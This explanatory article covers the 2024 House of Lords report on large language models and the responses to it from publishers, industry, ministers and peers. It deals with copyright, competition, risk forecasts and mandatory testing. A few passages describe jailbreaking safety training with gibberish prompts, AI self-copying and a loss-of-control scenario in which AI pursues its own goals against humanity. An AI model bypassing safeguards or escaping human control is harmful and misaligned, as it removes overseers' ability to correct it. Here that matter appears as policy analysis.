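# Reactions to the 2024 House of Lords Report on Large Language Models

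## What the report said and the policy it criticised, July 2023 to February 2024

On 2 February 2024 the Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, published *Large language models and generative AI*. Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language; ChatGPT runs on them. The committee's thirteen members argued that the government had become too focused on the most extreme dangers of AI. They wanted it to pay more attention to commerce, competition, and the authors and publishers whose work the models learn from. Publishers, trade bodies, technologists, other peers and ministers have since argued over that judgement.

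The House appoints the committee to consider the media, digital matters and the creative industries, and Baroness Stowell of Beeston chaired it at the time. Its members cannot change the law. They take evidence and make recommendations, and ministers then have two months to reply, according to UK Parliament's *AI large language models have started a global discussion about the future* (2024), a summary for general readers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which is responsible for UK AI policy, had to provide the reply. It did so on 2 May 2024, according to UK Parliament's *Large language models*.

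### The turn towards frontier AI

The inquiry opened on 7 July 2023, while UK policy was changing. In a White Paper that March, ministers had set out what they called a pro-innovation approach. Existing regulators would each apply five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, in their own sectors. Ministers would not create a new AI regulator or give the principles new statutory force.

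The committee used official announcements to trace what happened next. In April 2023 the government promised £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, whose work included building British capability and encouraging the adoption of safe models. In June the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a global summit on AI safety, and DSIT chose the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce. On the day the inquiry opened, DSIT announced the end of the AI Council, which had advised on the growth and adoption of AI. In September the taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce, named after the usual term for the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation ceased to exist in the same month.

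The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The attending countries, including China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on the risks of frontier AI. The government also confirmed that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute, a state body to test frontier models and research their safety. (Ministers later renamed it the AI Security Institute.) Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, said its budget would be about £400 million to the end of the decade. The taskforce's older aims, such as wider use of AI in public services, stayed in DSIT as ordinary policy work.

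Hogarth had explained this order of priorities to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 12 September, eleven weeks into the job (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He told the members that private companies now defined the frontier, and that the state could not leave them "marking their own homework" on safety. Advisers in the field were warning that AI could offer new help with cyberattacks and biological attacks, so he would deal with national security first and opportunities afterwards, which he called "a sequencing challenge". He had hired ten researchers with frontier expertise. Baroness Harding of Winscombe replied that his advisory board had no ethicist on it. The committee took up her complaint in its final recommendations, which asked for ethicists and social scientists among the Institute's advisers.

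The members heard 41 expert witnesses and reviewed more than 900 pages of written evidence, with Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, as their specialist adviser. They chose to look three years ahead.

### Opportunity, competition and copyright

The committee's central complaint was that the government had pivoted "too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, had told the committee that ministers had gone into "the tunnel of safety and security risks", and the Open Data Institute thought big technology firms had largely shaped the summit's view of risk. The committee still called the summit a significant achievement. It argued that leadership in safety depends on having an industry. Moez Draief of the software company Mozilla.ai said that people often learn the skills needed for safety work by working on commercial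 models, and the Royal Academy of Engineering warned that a country which fell behind in development would lose influence over international standards. So the committee asked for a more positive vision of LLMs, with more computing power, more support for university spin-out companies, and a study of whether the state should commission its own model.

The evidence for the pivot is stronger in the government's tone than in its spending. Dame Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, told the members that the work remained balanced despite the public rhetoric, while Camrose conceded that the tone had veered between innovation and risk. The spending figures in the same chapter broadly support McLean. The government announced £900 million for a supercomputer and shared research computing in March 2023 and another £500 million in November, compared with £400 million for the Institute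 over the rest of the decade. Some of that computing would presumably serve safety research too, but the budgets show that the government was still pursuing growth. The committee partly acknowledged this by asking ministers to recalibrate their "political rhetoric and attention".

On competition, the committee had to weigh a dispute between developers of open and closed models. Open developers publish their models' weights, the numerical settings that training produces, so that anyone can download and adapt the models, while closed developers keep the weights private and give customers access only through their own services. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which releases open models, asked the government to make "open innovation and competition in AI an explicit policy objective". He feared a repeat of a digital economy with one search engine and three cloud providers. The committee noted that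 each side wanted rules that suited itself. It adopted Brooks's wording without "open innovation" and added that ministers should not favour either open or closed models.

That suspicion also lay behind the warning about regulatory capture, in which companies turn the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called the risk "real and growing". Officials knew less than the firms they dealt with, and some of the loudest warnings of catastrophe came from people who had built the models. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote that speculative claims about risk might lead to a "government-protected cartel". The committee quoted Neil Lawrence, professor of machine learning at Cambridge, who spoke of "a very serious danger of regulatory capture". In the transcript, he goes on in the same sentence to acknowledge "serious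 and important points around security" and bad actors' access to the models. The committee left this out of its section on capture but discussed security elsewhere.

The committee proposed procedural remedies: outside challenge to policy work, better technical training for officials, and measures of how new standards affect competition. It also wanted more openness about conflicts of interest, and cited the example of Hogarth, who had invested in AI companies before his appointment. Hogarth told the committee that he had reviewed every holding with DSIT's most senior official and was selling those that overlapped with the taskforce's work. The committee found no suggestion that his investments were linked to the change in policy, but it was concerned that DSIT had set no deadline for publicly confirming the sales. It asked for such confirmation within six months of any comparable appointment.

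The committee used its sharpest language on copyright. UK law lets researchers copy protected works for text and data mining (computer analysis of large collections) if their purpose is non-commercial. In 2022 the Intellectual Property Office proposed extending this exception to all commercial mining. The committee objected in an earlier report, the government backed away from the proposal, and the Office began brokering a voluntary code between AI developers and rightsholders (copyright owners). The government had promised the code for summer 2023, but it had not appeared by the end of the year.

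The two sides disagreed about both fairness and law. Dan Conway of the Publishers Association accused developers of infringing copyright "on an absolutely massive scale". OpenAI wrote that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". Microsoft compared training to reading, arguing that copyright does not protect ideas and that anyone may learn from a book. Hayleigh Bosher, a copyright scholar at Brunel University London, thought the comparison was misleading because developers, unlike people who read for interest, copy works for commercial purposes.

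The committee sided fully with the rightsholders on fairness, saying that developers should not profit from other people's work without permission or payment. It was more careful about the law, calling its application to LLMs "complex" and asking the government to publish a view, which Camrose had declined to give. It said ministers could not "sit on [their] hands for the next decade" until the courts had settled the matter. If the talks had not produced a code by spring 2024, the committee wanted the government to set out options, including new legislation, and rightsholders to gain a way to check what was in the training data. It did not choose between an opt-in system, in which developers must ask first, and an opt-out system, in which they may copy unless the owner objects.

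### The risk chapter

To compare dangers of very different sizes, the committee borrowed a scale from the National Risk Register, the government's public assessment of serious emergencies.

| Level | Economic damage | Deaths | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Tens of billions of pounds | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 |
| Significant | Billions of pounds | 201 to 1,000 | 400 to 2,000 |
| Moderate | Hundreds of millions of pounds | 41 to 200 | 81 to 400 |
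| Limited | Tens of millions of pounds | 9 to 40 | 18 to 80 |
| Minor | Millions of pounds | 1 to 8 | 1 to 17 |

The members expected that over the next three years LLMs would mainly make existing crimes easier and cheaper. They singled out cyberattacks, terrorism, synthetic images of child sexual abuse, and disinformation, and rated the likely impacts minor to moderate, meaning at most 200 deaths or costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds. Chris Anley of the security firm NCC Group had told them that attackers were gaining efficiency rather than a leap in ability. Lyric Jain, whose company Logically tracks disinformation, estimated that the Russian campaign around the 2016 US election had cost at least $10 million and that someone could now produce comparable material for $1,000. The impact scale suits some of these harms better than others. The committee's worst case for disinformation,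 a long dispute over whether a national election result was valid, is hard to place on it.

The committee considered a risk catastrophic if it could cause more than 1,000 UK deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. It described several ways this could happen. A model might help someone make and release a biological or chemical agent, though the attacker would still need expertise, materials and probably a sophisticated laboratory. More advanced models might lead to cyber weapons that improve and copy themselves. A model connected to the power grid or to military planning might also fail suddenly, with nobody able to trace the fault.

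The members judged such events "not likely within three years" but said they could not rule them out. They cited oral evidence and written submissions from the Royal Academy of Engineering, DSIT, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Three of these are developers, and the committee was worried about capture, although here the developers' evidence supported less alarm. McLean also admitted that nobody had agreed on warning signs for catastrophic AI risk, as governments have for pandemics. Without agreed signs to watch for, a three-year forecast cannot be very firm. The committee seems to have recognised this difficulty. It called the gap an "intelligence blind spot", saw "no cause for panic", and asked the Institute to publish likely technical pathways to catastrophe, with warning indicators, "as an immediate priority".

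The table does not include existential risk, a global threat to human life. In the chapter's scenario, people gradually hand important systems over to extremely capable AI for political, economic or military advantage, until they can no longer take back control or the AI pursues goals at odds with human welfare.

On 19 September 2023, two professors had set out the main positions in another session of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). Phil Blunsom, of Oxford and the LLM company Cohere, did "not see a strong existential risk from large language models", or at least not one that called for the kind of national response given to nuclear proliferation or climate change. Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, said he "would not completely disagree" about the models available at the time. He thought LLMs were not on the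 direct path to superintelligence but were "a piece of the puzzle", and that the biggest missing piece was long-term planning in the real world.

Russell gave the example of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which can look 60 or more moves ahead. Looking the same number of steps ahead, a robot that sends its motors a thousand commands a second would cover less than a tenth of a second. Humans get round this by planning at a high level (go to the meeting) and filling in the footsteps later. Nobody knew how to give a machine that ability, but many groups were working on it. Russell said some colleagues thought there might be "as little as five years" left to prepare. He was more conservative, but could not say with any certainty that it would take more than 20.

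The committee quoted Blunsom's doubt and Russell's 20-year figure but left out the five-year figure. It concluded that there was a "non-zero likelihood (remote chance)" of existential risks materialising, but that it was "almost certain" they would not do so within three years and "highly likely" they would not within ten. The committee gave no percentages for these phrases, and the ten-year forecast extends well beyond the period its inquiry covered. In the executive summary, it wrote more bluntly that wider concerns about existential risk "are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers". Its seven paragraphs on the subject did not call the concerns exaggerated. There, the members wrote that they hoped the concerns would decline as understanding grew, and that the government had a duty to "monitor all eventualities".

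Both statements can be true, since people may overrate a real danger. But calling a fear exaggerated requires some idea of how large the fear is and how large it should be, and the chapter gives neither. Peers who worried about loss of control attacked these paragraphs when the House debated the report in November 2024.

### Regulators and compulsory tests

At a hearing on 17 October 2023, Lord Kamall asked whether existing regulators would handle LLMs better than a single AI regulator could, according to the transcript published by UK Parliament. Katherine Holden of techUK, the technology trade body, wanted the UK to keep to its own "proportionate, risk-based and outcomes-focused" path. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, objected that the White Paper dealt more with the use of AI than its development, leaving regulators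 with little power over developers, where many problems begin. Both organisations said the White Paper's scheme would work only if the government properly staffed the central teams meant to help regulators.

The committee's view of the overall approach was closer to techUK's. It partly accepted Birtwistle's point, finding that developers "bear some responsibility" for their products and asking for a Law Commission review of how far their liability extends. It agreed with both techUK and Birtwistle about the central teams. DSIT had 23 people in them, and regulators who gave evidence in November did not seem to know what was happening.

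The committee went much further than the government on the most powerful models. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised early access to their models for safety research, but the committee thought it "naïve" to suppose that voluntary agreements would be enough in the long term. The recent upheaval at the top of OpenAI had shown that the people who make such promises can leave suddenly, and no Chinese developer had made one. No authority had a clear power to make a company withdraw a dangerous model after releasing it.

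The committee therefore recommended mandatory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact" models. Developers would have to share the results with the government, which could require changes, suspend a release, or order a recall. Russell had asked for something similar. He wanted regulators to set red lines, such as a system copying itself or advising terrorists on biological weapons, and to recall any product that crossed one, as aviation regulators had grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. He had also told the members that safety training added after a model is built does not work, because his group and others could defeat it by putting a string of gibberish in front of a forbidden question. Accordingly, the committee asked the Institute to find ways of encouraging developers to build systems that are "safe by design".

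It also gave the Institute the job of devising the tests, tracking open models after release, and finding ways to measure bias and other social harms. This much safety work is consistent with the committee's criticism of ministers as too preoccupied with safety if, as its members said, they objected to a narrow agenda and the neglect of everything else. Their position on legislation is harder to reconcile with their proposals. They rejected "extensive primary legislation aimed solely at LLMs" because the technology was too new, yet a power to stop a company from releasing its product would ordinarily need an Act of Parliament. The word "extensive" leaves room for a short Act, but the committee did not say what it should contain.

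## First responses and the government's answer, February to May 2024

DSIT rejected the committee's criticism on the day it appeared. "We do not accept this," a spokesperson said in a Press Association story published by LBC as *UK should be more positive about AI to avoid missing out on tech 'goldrush'* (2024). The department said it was already investing millions of pounds in AI for healthcare, education and business, and that Britain could attract jobs and investment only by dealing with the risks.

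Stowell made the case more bluntly to the press than her committee did in its report. She warned against caution over "far-off and improbable risks" and told ministers not to let "sci-fi end-of-the world scenarios" distract them. In the report's chapter on risk, the committee had declined to rule out a catastrophe even within three years. Some of the early argument was about her remarks to the press rather than the report itself.

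### Publishers and journalists

Organisations that own copyright or represent copyright owners welcomed the report most warmly. The Publishers Association, whose chief executive Dan Conway had given evidence, was pleased that the committee had backed many of its arguments. It said the committee agreed that developers should not use protected works without permission or payment, that the government should support licensing, that rightsholders should know what is in the training data, and that ministers should legislate if necessary.

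Tom West of Publishers' Licensing Services, which manages collective licences for publishers, told The Bookseller that he wanted a mix of direct licensing and voluntary collective licensing. Under direct licensing, a publisher makes its own deal with a developer, while under collective licensing one body sells permission to use the works of many owners. West's organisation would have an obvious role in collective deals. He thought the licensing market should evolve with demand, and his statement did not mention legislation.

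News publishers cared more about copyright law. Owen Meredith, chief executive of the News Media Association, hoped ministers would clarify how copyright applied to AI and set out options for new legislation, according to InPublishing's *NMA responds to report*. He also wanted transparency, consent and fair payment whenever developers used journalism. The committee had supported these aims in principle, but it had not said whether developers must get consent before using the work.

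This gap mattered to newspapers, as their evidence to the inquiry shows. Tobitt (2024), in *Copyright, news and gen AI*, reported that Guardian Media Group had found ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, scraping UK news sites with a crawler. ByteDance had not published the code that sites needed to block it, so the Guardian wanted an opt-in system. DMG Media, which publishes the Daily Mail, objected that Google ran several crawlers without making clear which fed its search engine and which fed its AI. A publisher that blocked the wrong one could lose readers. The committee dealt with DMG's complaint by asking developers to declare what their crawlers are for, but under an opt-out system publishers would still have to do the blocking.

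The Financial Times had asked for a clear statement that developers need licences, arguing that this would encourage developers to negotiate in good faith. Ministers could make such a statement at once. OpenAI was already making deals with the Associated Press and Axel Springer, so government support had commercial value for large publishers even if Parliament never changed the law.

Individual writers had less bargaining power. InPublishing reported that the National Union of Journalists welcomed the proposal to let rightsholders check training data, but had asked the committee for sanctions against developers who broke the rules and for accessible ways to claim compensation. A check would show reporters that a developer had copied their articles, but would not get them paid. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which represents writers, also welcomed the report and called the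 existing situation "profoundly unfair", according to Law360's *Ban Copyright Exploitation In AI Models, Lords Urge UK Gov't*.

### Trade bodies and the competition finding

Other trade bodies said less. techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released* summarised the recommendations without giving an opinion on them. In *Lords Committee Issues Response to LLMs and Generative AI*, the Advertising Association said it was "pleased" that the committee had recognised what LLMs could do for advertising, such as tailoring what customers see, and had mentioned the association's own optimism. It agreed with the call for better assessments and guardrails but did not mention copyright or competition.

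The competition finding drew much less comment than copyright. On publication day OpenUK (2024), the trade body for open technology, gave no verdict on the committee's recommendations, though one of them, that ministers should not favour closed models, seemed to suit its interests. OpenUK noted that the committee had mentioned it ten times, and reprinted a paragraph containing OpenUK's view that "open" technologies differ as much as cars and lorries do. It was also launching its own report on AI and openness. In the trade press, Computer Weekly's *AI* led with copyright and transparency and left Stowell's warning about dominant companies to the end.

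Stowell presented the argument at OpenUK's conference on 7 February. Leonard (2024) reported in *'Open source must be part of AI future', Lords committee* that she said small companies needed help to experiment with open-source tools, including access to powerful computers. She also urged the audience to take part in making policy.

Baroness Harding had suggested one reason for the quiet a day earlier, when Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State at DSIT, appeared before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. Harding said some smaller technology companies did not feel able to speak publicly because the largest firms were so dominant. She was talking about the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill, then before Parliament, but the same fear could have kept companies quiet about the report. A simpler explanation is that many of the companies that would benefit from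 a more open AI market did not yet exist, whereas publishers had established organisations to complain for them and could point to particular works they believed developers had copied.

### Safety against innovation

Tech Monitor reported that the committee's criticism had surprised industry observers, because the government had taken a hands-off approach to AI law. The committee had mostly complained about what ministers were focusing on. The observers' surprise would be reasonable if it had instead meant that rules were holding companies back.

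Carolina Sanchez, senior assurance technologist at the engineering firm Cambridge Consultants, made a similar objection. She told Tech Monitor that putting safety first in the design and use of AI "does not stifle innovation". She thought that any delay comes from the procedures regulators add, and that clear rules speed innovation up, though she gave no evidence for the speedup. The committee agreed with much of her position. It too wanted safety built in from the start, and Stowell told the OpenUK conference that developers needed to know "what 'good' looks like". Sanchez's objection does not settle whether ministers had neglected commercial policy while they concentrated on safety.

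The committee's supporters wanted different changes. Ivana Bartoletti, head of privacy and AI governance at the IT company Wipro, told Verdict that a focus on existential risk was the wrong way forward. She wanted more work on disinformation, deepfakes and systems that reproduce inequality, which would also count as safety work. Laura Petrone, an analyst at the research company GlobalData, praised the emphasis on business. She also said the Bletchley summit had shown a strong consensus on immediate risks. That reading is generous, since Sunak had called the summit to discuss frontier AI.

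Published responses from organisations that work on catastrophic AI risk are hard to find. Donelan gave the fullest reply in these months to the committee's ranking of risks, at the hearing on 6 February. The government had published its response to the White Paper consultation that day, and Stowell asked why DSIT had rejected her report when the two documents had so much in common. Donelan agreed that they did but disputed the charge of imbalance. She called safety and innovation "two sides of the same coin", since people and businesses would not adopt technology that frightened them. She blamed the catastrophic tone partly on news outlets looking for clicks.

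Harding then asked which risks the AI Safety Institute should act on now, and which were matters for research that might affect their children in 50 years' time. Donelan called this "the wrong positioning". She said nobody knew when the risks would arrive, and that some could be only two months away because developers were about to release new models. Emran Mian, the senior DSIT official beside her, said the department avoided the terms "near-term" and "long-term" for the same reason.

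Donelan had the stronger argument on timing. Harding's 50 years was far longer than the periods Stuart Russell had discussed with the committee, and the members themselves had found no agreed warning signs. Without such signs, it is difficult to postpone work on a danger. But Donelan also said that the government should prioritise every category of risk, which doesn't help to divide a budget. Harding asked whether the agencies dealing with cyberattacks, terrorism and disinformation had received more money. Donelan mentioned £10 million to improve regulators' skills. "That sounded like no," Harding replied. Donelan then added that many regulators had recently had budget settlements.

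By March Stowell had moderated her language a little. In a Lords debate on the 22nd, she opposed a private member's bill to create an AI authority. She said in her speech, reproduced in *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024), that she did not wish to "downplay the risks", though she still complained about "existential sci-fi scenarios". She also insisted that safety tests must not stop new companies from entering the market. The committee had asked for both compulsory tests and more competition, and a badly designed test could easily hinder competition.

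### The government's response

The formal response was much friendlier than the statement of 2 February. In a covering letter of 17 April, Donelan (2024) said she was pleased that the committee supported the government's overall approach. The committee published the response on 2 May.

The government answered the charge of a narrow focus by listing its spending. It had invested more than £3.5 billion in AI since 2014, including £1.5 billion in computing, £370 million in British AI companies through the state-owned British Business Bank, and £290 million in skills. It listed £100 million for the AI Safety Institute. The figures are a weak answer to a complaint about changes since April 2023, because they cover a decade. The Institute looks small in this list partly because the government counted £100 million rather than the £400 million that Viscount Camrose had given as its budget to 2030.

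The committee's concern about skills had some basis. At the February hearing, Lord Hall of Birkenhead passed on a warning from University College London about a sharp fall in AI doctorates, and Donelan told him that the total number of students would be maintained. In April the government conceded that public money would pay for fewer students through its doctoral training centres, but it hoped private funding would make up the difference.

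Ministers included loss of control among the first risks that the Institute would study, alongside misuse and harm to society, but did not say whether they thought fears of human extinction were exaggerated. They answered the request for warning indicators by describing a government register of AI risks and an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They did not promise to publish any indicators.

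The government accepted much of the principle of mandatory testing but postponed a decision. It agreed that voluntary measures would not be enough indefinitely and that "some binding measures will ultimately be required" for the developers of the most capable systems, but it would not legislate until it better understood the risks and possible remedies. It set only one deadline, promising to publish an update on developers' responsibilities by the end of the year. It did not take up the proposed powers to suspend or recall a model.

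Waiting for evidence can be sensible when a technology is changing quickly, and the committee itself had opposed extensive legislation. But the government did not say how much evidence it needed, and compulsory access to models would be one way to collect it. Donelan had told the committee in February that the Institute was already testing models. Computer Weekly's *Lords say government must 'go beyond' current approach to LLMs* pointed out that, according to an April report in Politico, the Institute had been unable to test models extensively before release, despite the companies' promises at Bletchley. That supports the committee's view that it was naïve to rely on such promises.

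The government said more about liability. It reported early findings that existing law can make it hard to hold developers to account, so a business using AI may be responsible for faults that arose when someone else trained the model. It thought this might be discouraging companies from adopting AI. The committee had asked for a Law Commission review, and the government said it was engaging legal experts to examine the question.

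On competition, the government relied on the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill, which would give the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, stronger powers over large technology firms. It agreed that open-source AI would help competition, but wanted to keep the option of restricting the most powerful open models. It did not make competition an explicit aim of AI policy. In response to the warning about regulatory capture, Donelan said that everyone joining the Institute's research unit had to declare conflicts of interest, which DSIT would manage.

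The committee had asked for a study of a "sovereign" LLM, meaning one under British control. Stowell said in February that she had in mind a model built by a commercial developer and run by the government on its own secure systems. Mian doubted that the state should make a massive investment when private models were improving so fast and officials could adapt an existing one. Donelan said the Cabinet Office would look into the idea. By April the government had concluded that a sovereign model was "not suitable" at that stage and perhaps not feasible, because the market was immature. It would work on adapting openly available models and keep the matter under review. Mian's argument about cost is a good one, but the government's response did not address the committee's worry about depending on foreign companies.

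The government conceded that its talks on copyright had failed because developers and rightsholders could not agree a voluntary code. Ministers restated the rule that copying a protected work infringes copyright unless the copier has a licence or an exception applies, but said that people disputed how this applied to AI. They refused to comment on cases before the courts. They agreed that developers should be more open about their training data and promised to work out what was technically feasible and proportionate, but gave no deadline.

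### Stowell's letter and Donelan's reply

In a letter on 2 May, the day the government's response came out, Stowell (2024) called its record on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating". She contrasted the £400 million for the Institute, and the Prime Minister's personal attention to it, with a "failed series of roundtables" on copyright. She also worried that a few large publishers would get licensing deals while many smaller ones got nothing.

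Stowell did not accept that the court cases prevented ministers from taking a position. Parliament's sub judice conventions discourage members from commenting on live cases, but she argued that they do not stop a minister from saying that the government intends to clarify the law. Donelan's own evidence supports her. In February Baroness Wheatcroft, who had declared an involvement with the Financial Times, asked whether the government had ruled out legislation to protect copyright. Donelan said it had not, although Getty Images' case against Stability AI was already on its way to trial. Stowell concluded that the government was avoiding taking sides, and that its reticence amounted to "a de facto endorsement of tech firms' practices".

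She repeated that competition should be an explicit objective, and asked for critics inside and outside government to check new policies and standards against it. She also wanted protection against regulatory capture to go beyond declarations of interest.

The complaint about excessive attention to safety, which had led the news in February, now took up one paragraph. Stowell welcomed the work on safety tests and the commercial projects that Donelan had listed, but noted that ministers had conceived many of the projects before the change in policy. The House of Lords' *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report* called for more action on copyright and market competition and did not mention the balance between safety and opportunity.

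The Publishers Association was equally unhappy with the response, which Conway called "deeply disappointing" in The Bookseller's *PA boss slams government response to Lords AI report* (2024). He had welcomed the principles of licensing and transparency in February, but now wanted firm commitments and a timetable. He said ministers should not wait for courts or foreign governments to decide the future of British publishing. A DSIT spokesperson told Computer Weekly that the department was supporting artists and wanted them to work in partnership with AI companies.

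A week later, on 9 May, Stowell asked Camrose in the Lords what practical help the government was giving to collective licensing, so that smaller rightsholders would not miss out. In the exchange, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2024), Camrose thanked her for the letter and spoke of difficult technical and jurisdictional problems. He welcomed private deals but did not name any help from the government.

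Donelan replied to the letter on 16 May in a document on the UK Parliament website. She changed her position on copyright slightly, accepting that the solution "may require legal clarification" as well as new technology. She had also agreed with her American counterpart to discuss how AI companies could be more open with rightsholders. She again gave no date.

Donelan said competition was already a core objective of the government's general plan for digital regulation. She explained that the government's new bill would apply where the regulator found "substantial and entrenched market power". The committee had wanted ministers to consider competition earlier, while they were writing the rules for AI, to prevent companies from becoming entrenched. Donelan did say that ministers would consider the effect on competition before legislating.

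Donelan's answer on regulatory capture was less convincing. She said the government now depended less on outside advice because it had hired its own experts, including researchers and engineers from leading AI companies. Hiring them may narrow the gap in knowledge between officials and companies, but it does little to prevent capture, since some of them came from those companies. She added that the Institute was not a regulator and would not decide what the rules should be.

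The committee published her reply on 23 May, the day after Sunak called a general election. The update on developers' responsibilities, due by the end of the year, would be up to the next government.

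## The Lords debate and the charge that frontier risk was played down, November 2024

The House of Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, after Labour had won the general election, so a new minister answered for the government. Twelve peers spoke over about two hours, including six who had worked on the inquiry. Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), the official record, contains the fullest public argument over the committee's conclusions. The motion asked the House only to "take note" of the report, so nobody voted on it. Many speakers concentrated on copyright and computing power, but the sharpest criticism concerned the report's few paragraphs on human extinction.

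### Strasburger's case

Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat who had not sat on the committee, began with dangers its members had listed, from cyberattacks to the release of a biological agent on a pandemic scale. He said these would come from people misusing the technology or handling it carelessly. He thought tight international regulation might reduce them, but he did not know how to stop bad actors in countries without rules.

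His main worry was that humans might lose control of AI. A system might become more intelligent than people and pursue goals of its own, "such as eliminating or enslaving" the human race. He saw no obvious answer. Keeping a model away from terrorists helps prevent misuse, but it does not help if the model is dangerous even with a careful owner.

Strasburger noted that the committee had spent seven of its report's 259 paragraphs on existential risk, which suggested to him that it "did not take that risk all that seriously". He said the committee's three-year forecast was no great comfort to anyone who hoped to live longer than three years. He also objected to its hope that concern would decline as understanding grew, saying "I am not happy to rely on hope where existential risk is concerned."

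The paragraph count is weak evidence that the report played down frontier risk. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee also gave 13 paragraphs to catastrophic risk, six to the uncontrolled spread of open models and 11 to testing the most powerful models. In the part on testing, it said that models able to plan and carry out tasks on their own might be a particular concern, which is close to Strasburger's fear. He could have put more emphasis on the lack of any specific recommendation in the existential risk section. He also left out the committee's ten-year forecast, which counters his joke about living longer than three years but, on one reading, also supports his case.

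Finally, Strasburger accepted that the chance of an existential disaster was small, but said that "we do not get a second chance" after one. He quoted Lord Rees, the Astronomer Royal, who had compared protection against devastating events to fire insurance and thought it worth "a substantial premium". Strasburger had also asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who had just won a Nobel prize, for some good news. Hinton thought about it and said, "It's a good time to be 76".

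A remote risk can still be serious. If the chance of extinction were one in 10,000, the expected loss in the UK, which has about 67 million people, would be 6,700 deaths. That is more than six times the committee's threshold for a catastrophic risk.

But the same calculation would justify spending money on almost any imaginable disaster, so the probability needs some evidence behind it. Insurers have long records of house fires, but nobody has comparable records for AI. Fire insurance also pays for rebuilding, whereas this spending would have to prevent the disaster, and Strasburger had just said that he could not see what would work. He thought commercial pressure was so strong that "anything that can be done, will be done, somewhere". If so, a British law could provide only limited protection. His argument supports research into the danger more than it supports any particular rule.

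### Griffiths and Knight

Lord Griffiths of Burry Port, a Labour peer, had been uneasy since the inquiry began. He recalled that Michael Wooldridge, the committee's specialist adviser, had urged members at the outset to focus on the technology's positive side while accepting that it had a negative one. Griffiths had "expressed a dissentient view".

Griffiths said he had told his colleagues more than once about Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who joined the Manhattan Project because Germany was developing atomic weapons. Rotblat left when the Germans stopped, and later won the Nobel Peace Prize for the Pugwash conferences he had set up. Griffiths drew the lesson that brilliant science can become dangerous once people make money or weapons from it, and that the public needs warnings from people who have worked on it. He wanted peers to encourage people like Hinton to speak.

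His recollection suggests that the report's optimistic tone was partly a choice made before most of the evidence arrived. It does not show that members ignored the evidence, since they later questioned Stuart Russell about superintelligence. Griffiths did not dispute their forecasts or offer his own. But his examples complicate the committee's suspicion of warnings from people who had built the models, because someone who has left a company has less to gain from rules that protect it. Rotblat had given up his work on the bomb, and Hinton, according to Strasburger, had resigned from Google so he could speak freely.

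Lord Knight of Weymouth, another Labour peer, had joined the committee after it finished the report, which he warmly recommended. He agreed that the government should offer a more positive vision of LLMs. He also said that AI "could pose an extinction risk to humanity", and that world leaders, scientists and the heads of leading AI companies had recognised this. He did not think catastrophe was imminent, but thought the risk needed "a regulatory response", and pointed out that governments already put guard-rails around medicine and defence.

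Knight's position is more coherent than the committee's executive summary, which combined the call for rebalancing with the claim that existential fears were exaggerated. A government can support university spin-out companies and also regulate the few developers working towards superintelligence, although the two policies compete for officials' time.

Viscount Camrose, who had been minister for AI during the inquiry and now spoke for the opposition, called the warnings from Strasburger, Griffiths and Lord Kamall "a very good corrective". He then singled out deliberate misuse by powers beyond British control, although Strasburger had said that misuse was not his main concern.

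### Reading the forecasts as percentages

Whether the committee played down the danger depends partly on what its forecasts meant. It expressed likelihood in phrases without percentages, but British intelligence analysts use the same phrases with fixed meanings. Defence Intelligence developed a common scale in the early 2000s, and analysts across the UK intelligence community were using an updated version by February 2023, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Intelligence* (2023). This "probability yardstick" has seven ranges, with gaps between them to avoid seeming more accurate than it is. The table uses the ranges in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), published a year after the report.

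| The committee's forecast | Meaning of the phrase on the yardstick | Implied chance that existential risks materialise |
|---|---|---|
| A "remote chance", with no period given | Above 0 to about 5% | Above 0 to about 5% |
| "Almost certain" not to happen within three years | About 95% to just under 100% | Above 0 to about 5% |
| "Highly likely" not to happen within ten years | About 80 to 90% | About 10 to 20% |

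The three-year forecast is consistent with "remote chance", but the ten-year forecast is not. An 80 to 90 per cent chance that a disaster will not happen within ten years means a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it will. Analysts would call that "highly unlikely", which is the next range up from "remote chance". The committee also put no time limit on its "remote chance", so that probability should be at least as high as the probability of a disaster within ten years.

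The three-year and ten-year forecasts can both be right. If the risk were the same each year and totalled 10 per cent over a decade, it would be about 3 per cent over the first three years. But telling policymakers that such concerns are exaggerated is very hard to reconcile with a chance of at least one in ten that a global threat to human life will materialise by 2034.

This is only one possible reading, because the committee did not say it was using the intelligence scale. Its "yardstick" was the National Risk Register, from which it had taken its table of deaths and costs. Some circumstantial evidence connects its wording to the scale. Officials use the scale to score malicious risks, such as terrorism, for the Register, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*. The committee also used "realistic possibility", another term from the scale, and put "remote chance"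 in brackets after "non-zero likelihood", as if translating it into standard vocabulary.

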